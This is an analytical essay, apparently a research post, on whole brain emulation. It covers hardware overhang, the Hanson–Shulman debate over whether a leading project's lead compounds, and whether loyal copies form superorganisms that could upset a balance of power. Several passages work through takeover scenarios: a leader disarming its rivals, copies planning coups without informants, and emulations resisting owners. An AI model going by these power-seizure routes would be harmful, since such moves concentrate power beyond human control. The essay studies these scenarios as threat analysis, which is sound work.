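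Hardly anyone expects human emulation to work tomorrow, though, and the number of possible emulations would grow if the science took until 2048. By then, 1,000 possible emulations would become about 20,000 if the world's computing power doubled only every five years, or about two million if it doubled every two years. On present evidence, a gradual arrival is more likely with today's hardware, but the likely order of inventions makes an overhang more likely by the time human emulation works.

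Better software could enlarge the overhang further. The LessWrong post cites an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that the brain's useful work may take about a thousandth as much computing as a detailed biological simulation. If engineers could reduce an emulation's memory to match, machines that held 1,000 emulations could hold a million. Engineers would probably find many of these savings only after they had a working emulation to test simpler versions against. A transition that began gradually could therefore become abrupt a year later, even with no new hardware.

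### If other AI arrives first

All of this assumes that people do the science at roughly their usual pace. Most forecasts now put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, ahead of human emulation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports that emulations, if anyone ever creates them, will probably come in the distant future, after AGI, or both. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds almost no overlap between the dates people expect for the two technologies.

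AI could then bring emulation forward. The post considers what would remain to be done if an AI could handle all the analysis and planning:

- Laboratories would need 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons learn, because each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on it.
- Scanning a mouse brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour would take another 2 to 4 months.
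- Scanning a human brain would take 2 to 4 months more.

Most of this work has to happen in sequence. By the post's estimate, a total of about six months would be very optimistic, and more than a year is more likely.

A gradual arrival is less likely in that case. The AI industry would already have built its data centres by the time the biology was ready, and that order produces an overhang. The post uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 5,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. The physical steps would also do little to close the gap between projects. A rival that started growing its neurons three months late would probably still be about three months behind at the end. If AI had meanwhile cut the doubling time of capability to a month, the leader would again have an eightfold advantage.

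However, the owners of the chips might not want to use them for emulations. The post estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, each of which would do most work more cheaply than the emulation. In an ordinary market, emulations might therefore stay rare for years despite the overhang. But a government or company that wanted loyal human minds for a political purpose could ignore the cost and quickly fill its machines with emulations.

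Premise 1 would also apply to AI systems. If they were already stronger than emulations, small leads among emulation projects would do little to preserve a balance of power, since whoever had the best AI might be able to overpower all of those projects.

The LessWrong post expects emulations to play a significant role mainly if governments first agree to halt the development of more advanced AI. It gives only about a 1 per cent chance that such a halt happens and that emulations prove useful during it. A halt could leave millions of AI chips underused, creating a large overhang of computing power just as research on emulation became more attractive. But governments able to enforce a halt would probably need to track those chips anyway, so they could limit how many each emulation project received and raise the limit slowly for all projects at once.

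## Whether the leading project's gains compound

The doubling formula assumes that the leader and its rival grow at the same pace. If the leader could use its emulations to improve emulation, it might grow faster than any rival, and even a short lead in a slow transition could widen year after year. Hanson and Shulman argued about this in November 2008, mostly over economics.

### Hanson's race

In *Emulations Go Foom*, a blog post later included in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson doubted that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He couldn't imagine many different ways to make an emulation, so he thought rivals could copy a successful method without rebuilding their whole project. He also expected dozens of groups to try, because exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most people's wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Most would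 fail within ten years, since few investors accept losses for longer than that, and each failure would show the others what not to try.

The first emulation might be very expensive to run. Its makers would look for ways to simulate the brain less exactly, checking after each shortcut that the emulation was still sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several factors of ten quite easily and then find further savings much harder. A few insights would bring large gains, but most of the progress would come from many small improvements, which different projects could find in different orders. Different projects might therefore be the first to build an emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to make one really cheap.

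Sales would start once an emulation cost much less than the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan. Selling might give away secrets, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. The revenue might also help the seller pull ahead, though regulators and customers could take months or years to accept the product.

Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team extraordinarily productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. However, Engelbart's tools only helped the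 staff he already had, while a project with a working emulation could multiply its staff by copying it.

### Shulman's reply

Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* starts from the point when an emulation becomes cheaper than a skilled employee. From then on, the project's cheapest way to add an engineer is to copy one it has already scanned. The copy knows the project's design, can study an unfamiliar field at high speed, and can then be duplicated as often as the hardware allows. The project no longer has to compete for scarce experts, and its progress depends on how many computers it can get. Shulman expected millions of copies of the project's best people to make much faster progress than the few thousand people of mixed ability who first made an emulation affordable.

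He didn't think the project would have to sell its emulations to pay for the computers. The emulations could anonymously write music, books and games for an existing company to sell online, while their files stayed on the project's machines. The project could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. It could prove it had emulations by producing a complex original text on any subject within moments of a request.

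This feedback can begin with the first working emulation only if that emulation is already cheap to run. At today's chip prices, an hour of emulated thinking would cost about 40 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. The economist James Miller, another guest in the debate, thought that someone would build an emulation for the prestige long before it was profitable. A group with $300 million could rent $3 billion worth of hardware for about a thousand off-peak hours, though the emulation might run at only a tenth of human speed. Everyone would then expect the cost to keep falling, and Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions on projects of their own. In that case, the project that first reached Shulman's threshold would already have well-funded rivals.

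### A model of the feedback

Shulman described the feedback with three quantities. Knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that a project has spent on improving its emulations. Hardware, h, is the amount of computing it has. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers it can run on one unit of hardware, and it rises as knowledge accumulates. The project therefore runs h × e researchers, who add to its knowledge at the rate

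ds/dt = h × e(s).

Shulman left the relation between efficiency and knowledge open. A simple choice is e(s) = s^a, where e is efficiency, s is knowledge, and the units are chosen so that any constant equals 1. Each doubling of knowledge then multiplies efficiency by 2^a. To run twice as many researchers on the same machines, a project has to quadruple its knowledge if a is 0.5, whereas if a is 2, doubling its knowledge lets it run four times as many.

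For a below 1, a project that starts from nothing has after t years

s = [(1 − a) × h × t]^(1/(1 − a)).

A project's capability here means the number of researchers it can run. If two projects have equal hardware but one starts L years earlier, the ratio of their capabilities t years after the first one starts is (t/(t − L))^(a/(1 − a)). This falls towards 1 as t grows, so the advantage of the head start fades. If the projects start together but one has H times the hardware, the ratio stays at H^(1/(1 − a)).

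If a = 0.5 and the leader has twice its rival's hardware, the leader's knowledge after t years is t² and the rival's is t²/4. Their efficiencies are the square roots of these, t and t/2. Multiplying hardware by efficiency gives the number of researchers each runs, which is 2t for the leader and t/2 for the rival, so the leader is four times as capable. A factor of two comes directly from the extra machines, and another factor of two comes from what the extra researchers have learned.

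If a equals 1, knowledge doubles at a steady rate. A head start then gives the leader the constant ratio in the lead formula, but extra hardware shortens the doubling time. If the rival's knowledge doubles every year, a leader with twice the hardware doubles its knowledge every six months, and after ten years it is 2,048 times as capable as the rival.

If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With a = 2, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so the formula reaches infinity after two years. Real growth would hit a limit before then, but the leader could get far ahead first. One month before the infinite point, it would be 4 times as capable as a rival with the same hardware that was a month behind, and one day before, it would be nearly 1,000 times as capable.

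| Value of a | One-year head start, equal hardware | Twice the hardware, same start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 in the leader's second year, 1.1 in its tenth | settles at 4 |
| 0.83 | 29 in the leader's second year, 1.7 in its tenth | settles at 59 |
| 1 | stays constant | widens without limit |
| Above 1 | widens without limit | widens without limit |

The third column shows why relying on *a* < 1 is worrying. When *a* is 0.83, head starts fade, but a twofold difference in hardware becomes a 59-fold difference in capability.

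Shulman thought that enough hardware would by itself cause an explosion. In this version of the model, hardware changes how fast a project improves, but whether the improvement accelerates depends on the parameter a. A sudden gain in hardware could still look like an explosion from outside. With a = 0.5, a project that got ten times as many machines would immediately be ten times as capable, and eventually about 100 times as capable as it would have been without them.

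The model also keeps hardware fixed. If a project could sell some of its emulations' work and buy hardware (h) in proportion to its knowledge (s), its knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to s^(1 + a). The leader's relative lead would then widen for any a above zero. This could not last long, because chip factories take time to build and the price of emulated work would fall as more of it was sold.

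### Wholesale researchers and borrowed money

Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. He argued that a firm gets richer by selling a product for more than it costs to make, but being rich does not make it better at finding further improvements, and anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its researchers at wholesale prices and that this advantage compounds. Hanson replied that a firm's own product is not cheap for it to use, because the firm gives up what a customer would have paid.

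Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and customers would pay $200. By Hanson's reasoning, an hour of research inside the project costs it the $200 it could have charged a customer, which is the same as a rival would pay to rent a copy. He added that if buying from oneself at wholesale prices were a big advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to get it. But conglomerates usually work better after they are broken into smaller firms.

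This is a good argument if the leader will rent its engineers to anyone, including its rivals. But if it keeps them to itself, $2 million buys it 40,000 hours of emulated work at $50 an hour, while a rival hiring human engineers at $200 an hour gets 10,000 hours for the same money. The leader does give up sales worth as much as $8 million, which might persuade it to sell, but the 40,000 hours of research are just as useful to it. It would also give up less as the project grew, since offering a million copies for rent would push their price down towards $50.

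Shulman thought that even a firm interested only in profit might wait to sell emulation technology. While it alone knew how to make a cost-effective emulation, its research money would go much further than anyone else's. Once it sold the technology, it could not count on the law to protect its designs, and competition would drive down its returns. So the firm might earn more of the revenue that Hanson thought would be irresistible if it sold later.

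Miller objected that the rival could borrow all the money it wanted as long as investors expected it to make a profit in the long run, so the leader would have no financial advantage. How much borrowing helps the rival depends on a. If a is below 1, the leader's lasting advantage comes from its hardware, so a rival that borrows enough to match that hardware will gradually catch up. If a equals 1, matching the hardware stops the gap from growing but does not close it. If a is above 1, the rival keeps falling behind even with equal hardware, and lenders who understood this would have little reason to finance it.

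Money is also a poor substitute for people with rare skills. A rival without a cost-effective emulation can offer higher salaries, but it can't hire a million specialists in brain emulation if only a few thousand exist. Shulman added that loans need courts that can enforce them. A project that expected its emulations to make it more powerful than the courts could promise absurdly high interest, but its lenders would have to trust it to pay.

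### Leaks

Leaks can keep a gap from widening even if the hardware stays unequal. Suppose a = 1, the leader has twice the rival's hardware, and the rival's own research would double its knowledge every year. Without leaks, the ratio of the leader's knowledge to the rival's doubles every year. Now suppose leaks would close half of any knowledge gap within a year if the leader learned nothing new. The leader's knowledge then settles at twice the rival's, and its capability at four times the rival's. The capability ratio settles at about 2.3 if leaks close half the gap every two months, and at 12 if they close half every five years. When a is above 1, leaks of this kind only postpone the runaway.

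Hanson and Shulman disagreed about how fast such leaks would happen. Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and gave Google and the investment firm Renaissance as examples. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, because many of the project's scientists sympathised with communism. Hanson agreed that people sometimes keep secrets, but claimed that human projects leak far more than the first humans leaked to chimpanzees, which could not copy a better brain at all. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he still held that a single project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long.

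Selling emulated work would not necessarily reveal how the emulations are made. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies sell a service and keep its code private. AI companies now do this with their best models, and their rivals still follow closely. Hanson noted in *Foom Update* (2022) that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2026 finding that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. It also reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, a four-month lead means being able to complete tasks about 2.5 times as long.

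These companies have begun to use their products as researchers, much as Shulman described. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. So far, rivals have kept up. This is only weak evidence about emulations, because people still supervise or do most of the work, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to make progress self-reinforcing.

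An emulation would also be unusually valuable to steal. A thief who took a company's source code would still have to work out how to use it. A copied emulation of one of the company's engineers could help with that, because that person would remember why the team had made each choice and which attempts had failed, but they might refuse.

### If a government takes over the project

Shulman thought it absurd to expect a company to keep emulation technology to itself for long. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood it would probably nationalise the firm, since emulations could upset the military balance and leave most people unable to earn a living. Hanson answered that governments let electronics develop with little regulation, and that Shulman needed to show why emulations would be different. Neither had evidence from a comparable case. Shulman's prediction seems more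 plausible once an emulation can do skilled work cheaply, because its military uses would then be hard to overlook. Before that, officials might see emulation as only an expensive scientific demonstration.

A government takeover would change both the leading project's hardware and the number of its competitors. Suppose the United States government gave one project all the machines of the five American companies that owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That project would have about 2.4 times as much hardware as everyone else combined. With a = 0.5, it would end up about six times as capable as a single rival with all the remaining hardware. Most rivals would have far less hardware than that.

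Nationalisation would also weaken some of the forces that Hanson and Miller relied on. It might merge competing companies in the same country into one project. The government could forbid sales and reserve chips for itself, and a foreign rival could not buy those chips however much it borrowed. But a takeover would not guarantee secrecy, as the Manhattan Project showed, and it would alert every other government that the technology was worth an emergency programme.

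### Estimates of a

No one has measured a for emulation software, because none exists. The nearest evidence comes from AI studies of how much software improves each time researchers double their efforts. This quantity, called the returns to research effort, or r, plays the same role as a, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. The models behind these studies also account for researchers duplicating one another's work, but this changes neither the threshold nor the lasting ratio that a hardware advantage produces.

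Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closest to measuring Shulman's e. His central estimate is that the computing needed to run an AI model at a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07. When he allowed for uncertainty in his inputs, 56 per cent of his simulated results were above 1.

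Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared progress in three fields of AI with the number of papers published in each. Tadepalli sets two of their results beside an earlier estimate for computer chess:

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
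| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The third field, reinforcement learning, has an even wider range, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best record of results, because researchers can follow programs' ratings over time, and its central estimate is the lowest.

All the input data are weak. A count of papers about language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a design for connecting network layers that was borrowed from computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill used the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing instead of papers, their figures implied returns of about 0.96 for language models. If r is near 1, small errors of this kind determine whether the model predicts that a lead will fade or grow at an accelerating rate.

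### Research that also needs hardware

Researchers need computers for experiments as well as time to think, which all of these comparisons leave out. A million new researchers can't all run experiments on the same machines. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes one formula in which an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers on today's hardware would speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the result depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If thinking is a poor substitute, an intelligence explosion can't happen on fixed hardware unless it would have happened with human researchers alone.

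Their data gave opposite answers depending on how large experiments need to be. Thinking could replace computing if small experiments were enough, but the two were strong complements if experiments had to grow with the largest AI models. Josephson found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing to discover and test, which favours the assumption that experiments have to grow.

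Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at AI companies. If machines for experiments stay fixed and only the number of researchers grows, then under a standard formula the effective value of r falls to a third of its original value, which puts all their estimates below 1. Head starts would then fade between projects with equal hardware. But a project with more hardware could run more experiments as well as more researchers. Using their estimate of r for computer vision, a project with twice its rival's hardware would eventually be about nine times as capable.

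### How far this applies to emulations

Tadepalli finds that AI progress can compound only if AI both becomes cheaper to run and takes over new kinds of research work fast enough. An accurate emulation of an engineer could do all of the engineer's mental work from its first day, so only the condition about cost would remain. His estimate of 1.07 is therefore probably the most relevant of the four.

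Even so, it may be too high for emulations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress in AI software might come from better training data, and much of the gain in efficiency from a few changes that help only in very large models. An emulation gets its knowledge from a scanned brain, so better training data would not make it cheaper to run. Hanson's view of the brain also suggests a lower figure. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reprints a passage in which Hanson compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where the overall design matters less than a mass of useful detail. He was arguing against sudden leaps in AI, but if he is right about brains, an engineer who simplifies an emulation will find many small savings and few large ones.

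Tests would slow the work further. An engineer who removes some of the chemistry from a simulated neuron can immediately measure how much computation this saves, but may need to watch the emulation live through two years to be confident that it won't slowly go mad. At five times human speed, which is about the limit for current chips, this takes nearly five months. Running extra copies lets the project test more shortcuts at once without shortening any one test. A project in a hurry could skip the long tests and accept the danger to its own engineers.

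The feedback also depends on emulated engineers being the best researchers available, and on one project having all of them. If AI can do the same research for less, rivals can rent it, and the first project to build an emulation gains no special advantage in improving the next version.

These gains probably have a ceiling, too. If the brain's useful work takes about a thousandth as much computing as a detailed simulation of the brain, engineers can cut the computing an emulation needs by a factor of about 1,000 at most. With a = 1.5, they would reach that ceiling once they had increased their knowledge 100-fold. After that, only more or better hardware would help. A rival one year behind with the same hardware would reach the ceiling a year later, so the runaway would be temporary. But if the leader reached the ceiling in less than a year, it could be up to 1,000 times as capable as its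 rival for part of its one-year lead, which might be long enough to disarm the rival.

Shulman did not expect the leader to stop at that ceiling. He asked Hanson whether a million copies of a brilliant researcher, each running a thousand times as fast as a person, would fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. If later chips allowed speeds near that, a project that had run out of ways to improve its emulations could have them work on AI instead, and its lead might start to grow again.

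## How many independent powers a population of copies contains

Suppose one data centre runs emulations of a million different people, and another runs a million copies of a single engineer. The two might do about the same amount of work. But if somebody proposed seizing the national power grid, the million different people would disagree, as the residents of any large city would, while the copies might all give the same answer and so could count as one party in a balance of power.

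Whether copies act as a single power depends on loyalty as well as descent. The engineers all belong to one lineage, but they form a superorganism only if they are also willing to be deleted for their shared aims. A lineage stops being a superorganism if its members fall out. A united bloc can also contain more than one lineage. For example, in a comment on *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman imagined a chief executive who scans close friends and relatives, then tests their friendship again once they are uploads.

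The human body is an example of many copies working together. Nearly all of its forty trillion cells pass nothing on to the next generation and work for the few sperm or egg cells that do (John Templeton Foundation, 2020). The body's cells share one genome, and copies of an emulation would have even more in common because they would also start with the same memories. But an emulation, unlike a skin cell, could reconsider whether to keep working for the others.

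### Wanting the same thing and acting together

Copies start out with the same values but may want different outcomes. If Anna cares most about staying alive and keeping her house, each of a thousand copies of her will want to stay alive and live in that house, which makes them rivals for it. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* similarly argued that a shared belief that the individual comes first would do little to help copies cooperate, while copies who put their chain of command ahead of their own lives could work together even if they disagreed about everything else.

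Even copies who want the same outcome have to find out what the others are doing. If ten thousand of them notice that two bridges need guarding, they may all decide to guard the same one. They can avoid this by agreeing on a rule before they split, for example that even-numbered copies go to the northern bridge. But no rule covers everything, and once events depart from the plan, the copies, like any other army, need messages, officers and a way to settle disputes.

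People with very different values also act together when they have contracts, wages, laws or a common enemy. The number of independent powers therefore depends on who would take the same side in a serious conflict, whatever their reasons. Shulman and Hanson disagree about how often copies of one person would side with each other.

### Shulman's case for superorganisms

People are much more productive at some moments than at others, because they get tired, bored or distracted, and they sleep. Shulman describes how an operator could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a copy from that moment for each short task. The operator would delete the copy when it finished and give its hardware to a fresh one. For a longer job, one copy could study the background first, and the operator would then save its state as the starting point for later copies. Shulman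 thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of emulations, and most people would rather escape than be deleted.

Training could bring larger gains because each round builds on the last. An operator could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, then start the next round from the one that learned most. The operator could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so this too depends on copies who accept deletion. Some improvements would work only on that particular mind, so a rival lineage could not use them and would find it harder to catch up.

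Loyalty tests and regular restarts from a saved state could keep copies' motives steady, but copies who expect to change might resist being replaced. Members of a superorganism would agree in advance to be deleted, before their experiences gave them other aims. Any number of copies with the same motives could then act together without needing a legal system to enforce their cooperation.

Shulman didn't think this required a new kind of person. He cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Someone who takes the first view might see being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as forgetting an evening. Others might consent even though they believe deletion is death. A soldier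 willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life.

The survey question covered only a person's successors, but a copy in a superorganism also has to make sacrifices for copies that exist alongside it. Shulman argued that even a fairly selfish person would try to encourage such sacrifices. Suppose A is about to split into B and C, and cares equally about both but about nobody else. After the split, B might take $1 for herself at a cost of $10 to C. A would dislike that outcome, so before she splits she has a reason to train herself to care about her fellow copies.

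Competition would spread these habits. If a lineage that accepts deletion gets twice as much work out of each machine, it can pay up to twice as much rent for the machine and still charge customers the same price. Once wages have fallen close to the cost of hardware, its rivals can't match that rent, so they lose their machines. A government could forbid the practice, but its economy might fall behind those of countries that allowed it. Shulman added that a superorganism could risk losses in a nuclear war that no ordinary population would accept. He concluded that superorganisms would probably eventually make up most of the emulation population, unless a global authority could control the competition.

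This argument needs only one suitable person. If one highly productive volunteer in a thousand is comfortable with deletion, a project can scan that volunteer. But the competition Hanson describes selects more clearly for acceptance of deletion than for loyalty. In *The Age of Em*, he also expects most work to fall to short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. A spur starts at the beginning of a workday and ends or retires by its close, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three. He thinks emulations would see a spur's end as a part of their life they had chosen not to remember. Two copies that accept ending this way could still compete for the same contract.

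Shulman has a better argument for expecting loyalty, which concerns a lineage that has trained an unusually good engineer. The lineage earns most by keeping copies scarce, but each copy could make money by secretly licensing another. Patents would be hard to enforce because labour would be worth far more to pirates than any program is today. If the copies cared about the lineage's common profits, they could refrain from licensing each other. They would have to turn down money when nobody is watching, which is a much stronger requirement than being relaxed about deletion.

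### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson granted that creatures who share values coordinate better, though perhaps not by much, and he thought shared values would take a lot of resources to maintain. He noted that values agree more closely within one animal's brain than across its family or species, and more closely within a team or firm than across a nation. The systems that win out often enforce loyalty in small groups and get much less of it in large ones. If copying made loyalty easier to maintain, he would expect loyal groups to become somewhat larger, but not so large that one covered the world.

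The pattern is real, but every group in it has had to recruit or raise its members separately. Unlike the people of a nation, 50 million copies in a lineage would all start with the same childhood, so Hanson's examples are weak evidence of how united the lineage would be on its first day. They are better evidence of how united it would be after its members had spent years in different places doing different jobs.

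Hanson expected those years to matter because he doubted that anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it. Even if he was right, an operator could copy a whole mind, values included, without having to find the values. So this point alone would not undermine Shulman's argument, though a contributor to the discussion thread *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* thought it would. It does create a problem when a copy has learned something useful and also become less loyal. If nobody can separate the two changes, the operator has to keep both or lose both.

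Specialised work makes this choice unavoidable. Hanson noted that the copy with the best average performance across many tasks may be much worse at each of them than a specialist. It may also be impossible to merge copies who have adapted to different tasks into one mind with all their skills. Shulman's method can handle specialists by saving each of them after training. But if a lineage trains a general, a lawyer and a chip designer for ten subjective years each, regular restarts only return the general to the end of her training, not to the time before it, when she and the lawyer would have agreed about everything.

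The time since two copies split is probably a better guide to their loyalty than their common descent. Ten years of training would take two weeks of calendar time at 260 times human speed, and at least two years on current chips. Copies that trained separately for ten years would not necessarily become enemies. Doctors and army officers train separately for about that long and mostly remain loyal to the same country, though they develop their own professional interests and argue about budgets.

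Hanson also suspected that making people extremely loyal would weaken something else, such as their mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have already spent a long time adapting human minds to loyal teams. This is a stronger objection to redesigning people than to choosing them, since some people are already far more devoted to a cause than others, and a project could scan one of them.

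Hanson's main alternative to loyalty was property and contract. Farmers have always faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and they managed without belonging to a superorganism. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to terms, including what the copy would own at the start and that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, so extending those rights to dealings between copies of one person would take little extra effort.

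Hanson's argument that contracts can achieve most of the economic gains is persuasive for accountants and builders, but less so for people trying to seize power. No court will enforce a contract between conspirators, so each has to trust the others not to betray them. Shulman listed political action among the activities in which a superorganism could coordinate when legal methods were unavailable. Loyal copies may therefore keep a large advantage in the kind of conflict that decides whether a balance of power survives.

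### Twins, factions and clans

Hanson and Shulman had already argued about loyalty in 2008. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected companies to choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and thought such people unlikely to be fanatically loyal. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. Shulman replied that the copies would know they risked an uncontrolled race between everyone who could make emulations if their cartel broke up. They could settle disagreements by voting and use force against any copy that ignored the result. A lineage that did this would still be one power, just as a state with a quarrelsome parliament is.

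Twins cooperate more than most people. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Identical twins cooperated more often and for longer. Observatory's *The Science of Twins and the Human Fascination With Them* reports that identical twins raised apart generally form closer ties than fraternal twins raised apart, probably because they notice how alike they are. Copies who met for the first time after years of separate work might form similar ties.

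An experiment with real money gives a more exact measure. According to MIT Sloan (2022), Moshe Levy and his colleague Andrew Lo asked people how much they would pay for somebody else to receive $50. The recipients ranged from strangers to identical twins. The researchers were testing Hamilton's rule, a principle from evolutionary biology by which an animal should help a relative if

r × B > C,

where r is the share of genes they have in common through descent, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper. The rule predicts that people will pay up to $50 for an identical twin, $25 for a full sibling and about $6 for a cousin. The amounts people offered followed the rule closely.

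If copies felt about each other as identical twins do, r would be 1, and each copy would make any sacrifice that helped the others more than it hurt itself. That is almost exactly what Shulman's superorganism requires. But it would be rash to infer from choices about $50 that a copy would accept deletion, or give up command of an army it could keep. Copies might also compete for the same house, spouse and bank account, which twins don't. On the other hand, unlike twins, copies remember the same life up to the moment they were copied.

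By 2016, Hanson himself expected lineages to be fairly united. In *The Age of Em*, he calls a lineage a clan and expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Clans would borrow money, accept legal liability, bargain over wages and take part in politics as single units, and they would try to stop members from arguing or competing with one another. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He worries that members would favour their own clan at work so much that organisations would need strict rules against it.

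Hanson also thought emulations who made a plan and then split up to carry it out would probably feel that they were all the same person. The economics site Econlib reprints part of this passage, along with his comparison of an emulation among other clans to an expatriate from a planet of billions of "super-twins". Planning before copying is a serious problem for anyone trying to prevent a coup, because a person could work out the whole scheme alone and then make 10,000 copies. During the planning, there would be no recruits who could inform on the plot and no messages for the police to intercept.

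But Hanson's clans would compete with teams for their members' loyalty. He expects teams with members from different clans to be copied whole and to develop their own cultures soon afterwards. Most emulations would feel secure about their clan, so they would focus on identifying with their job, team and associates. If two clans came into conflict, many of their members would have worked beside someone from the other clan ever since they were copied, which might keep some of them from joining in.

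Copies can also become a bloc because other people treat them alike. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, a post from the 2008 debate, Shulman imagined a Google server farm that runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. Customers switch to a new programming language, copies of another programmer, Bob, who know the language offer to do the work for less, and Google prepares to evict every Alice. The Alices could resist together without being unusually devoted to one another, because they all have the same skills and face the same deadline. Copies of other people who expect to be evicted next also have a reason to help them.

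Shulman used the example to pose a dilemma for Hanson. If the Alices would fight, owners of capital could lose control of their emulations. If they would not resist, owners could control emulations well enough to build an obedient army of them. Power could lie with one lineage, an alliance of threatened lineages, or Google, so the number of independent powers varies, but in each case it is far smaller than the number of Alices.

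### Minds that merge

All of this assumes that minds stay separate after copying. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considers what would happen if emulations could join together. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and when surgeons cut them, each half behaves in some ways like a separate mind. Sotala and Valpola propose doing the opposite, joining separate minds by connecting them. If one computer emulates both Albert and Bob, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's might be no different from connecting two of Albert's. With enough connections, which they estimate to be at least millions, each could eventually recall what the other knows. A more limited connection might only pass information occasionally.

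Allies have to worry that one of them will break their agreement. Fully merging two minds would remove that risk, because neither would remain as a separate party who could break it. Sotala and Valpola give the example of a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests and another devoted to Sweden's. The two might merge into one that pursues both aims, since these rarely clash. If such mergers were common, it might make more sense to count aims than minds.

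Merging minds would also answer part of Hanson's objection about specialists, since the general and the lawyer could pool what they had learned. But Sotala and Valpola admit that they pass over most of the technical details, and they see many reasons for minds to refuse. Merging exposes every secret, and an enemy could send a deliberately damaged mind. Two communists might merge, discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, and want to separate again, which may no longer be possible. Combining two people's memories is also a long way off, since researchers have not yet worked out how to let an emulated fly form a memory. If merging ever becomes possible, two powers could become one without any visible change in the number of machines.

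### Counting powers by their shares

Political scientists face a similar counting problem with parliaments. A parliament with two large parties and eight tiny ones has ten parties on paper, but it behaves more like a two-party system. They often deal with this by calculating an effective number, and the same formula works for lineages:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each s is one party's share of the total. For a balance of power, the shares should measure whatever ability would decide a conflict, such as fighting or breaking into computers, and not the number of copies. If n parties have equal shares, N equals n. If the shares are unequal, N is smaller.

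Suppose four lineages hold 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the power. The squares of their shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42, so N is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. It stays at 2.4 whether the four lineages run 40 copies between them or 40 billion. The 0.42 is also the chance that two units of power picked at random belong to the same lineage.

The result depends on the assumption that each lineage is united and independent:

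| What happens to the four lineages | Shares (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts as one party | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 2.4 |
| The largest splits into two equal factions | 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | 4.2 |
| All four split into two equal factions | 30, 30, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |
| The three smaller ones form a lasting alliance | 60, 40 | 1.9 |
| One company owns all the hardware and can pause any of them | 100 | 1 |

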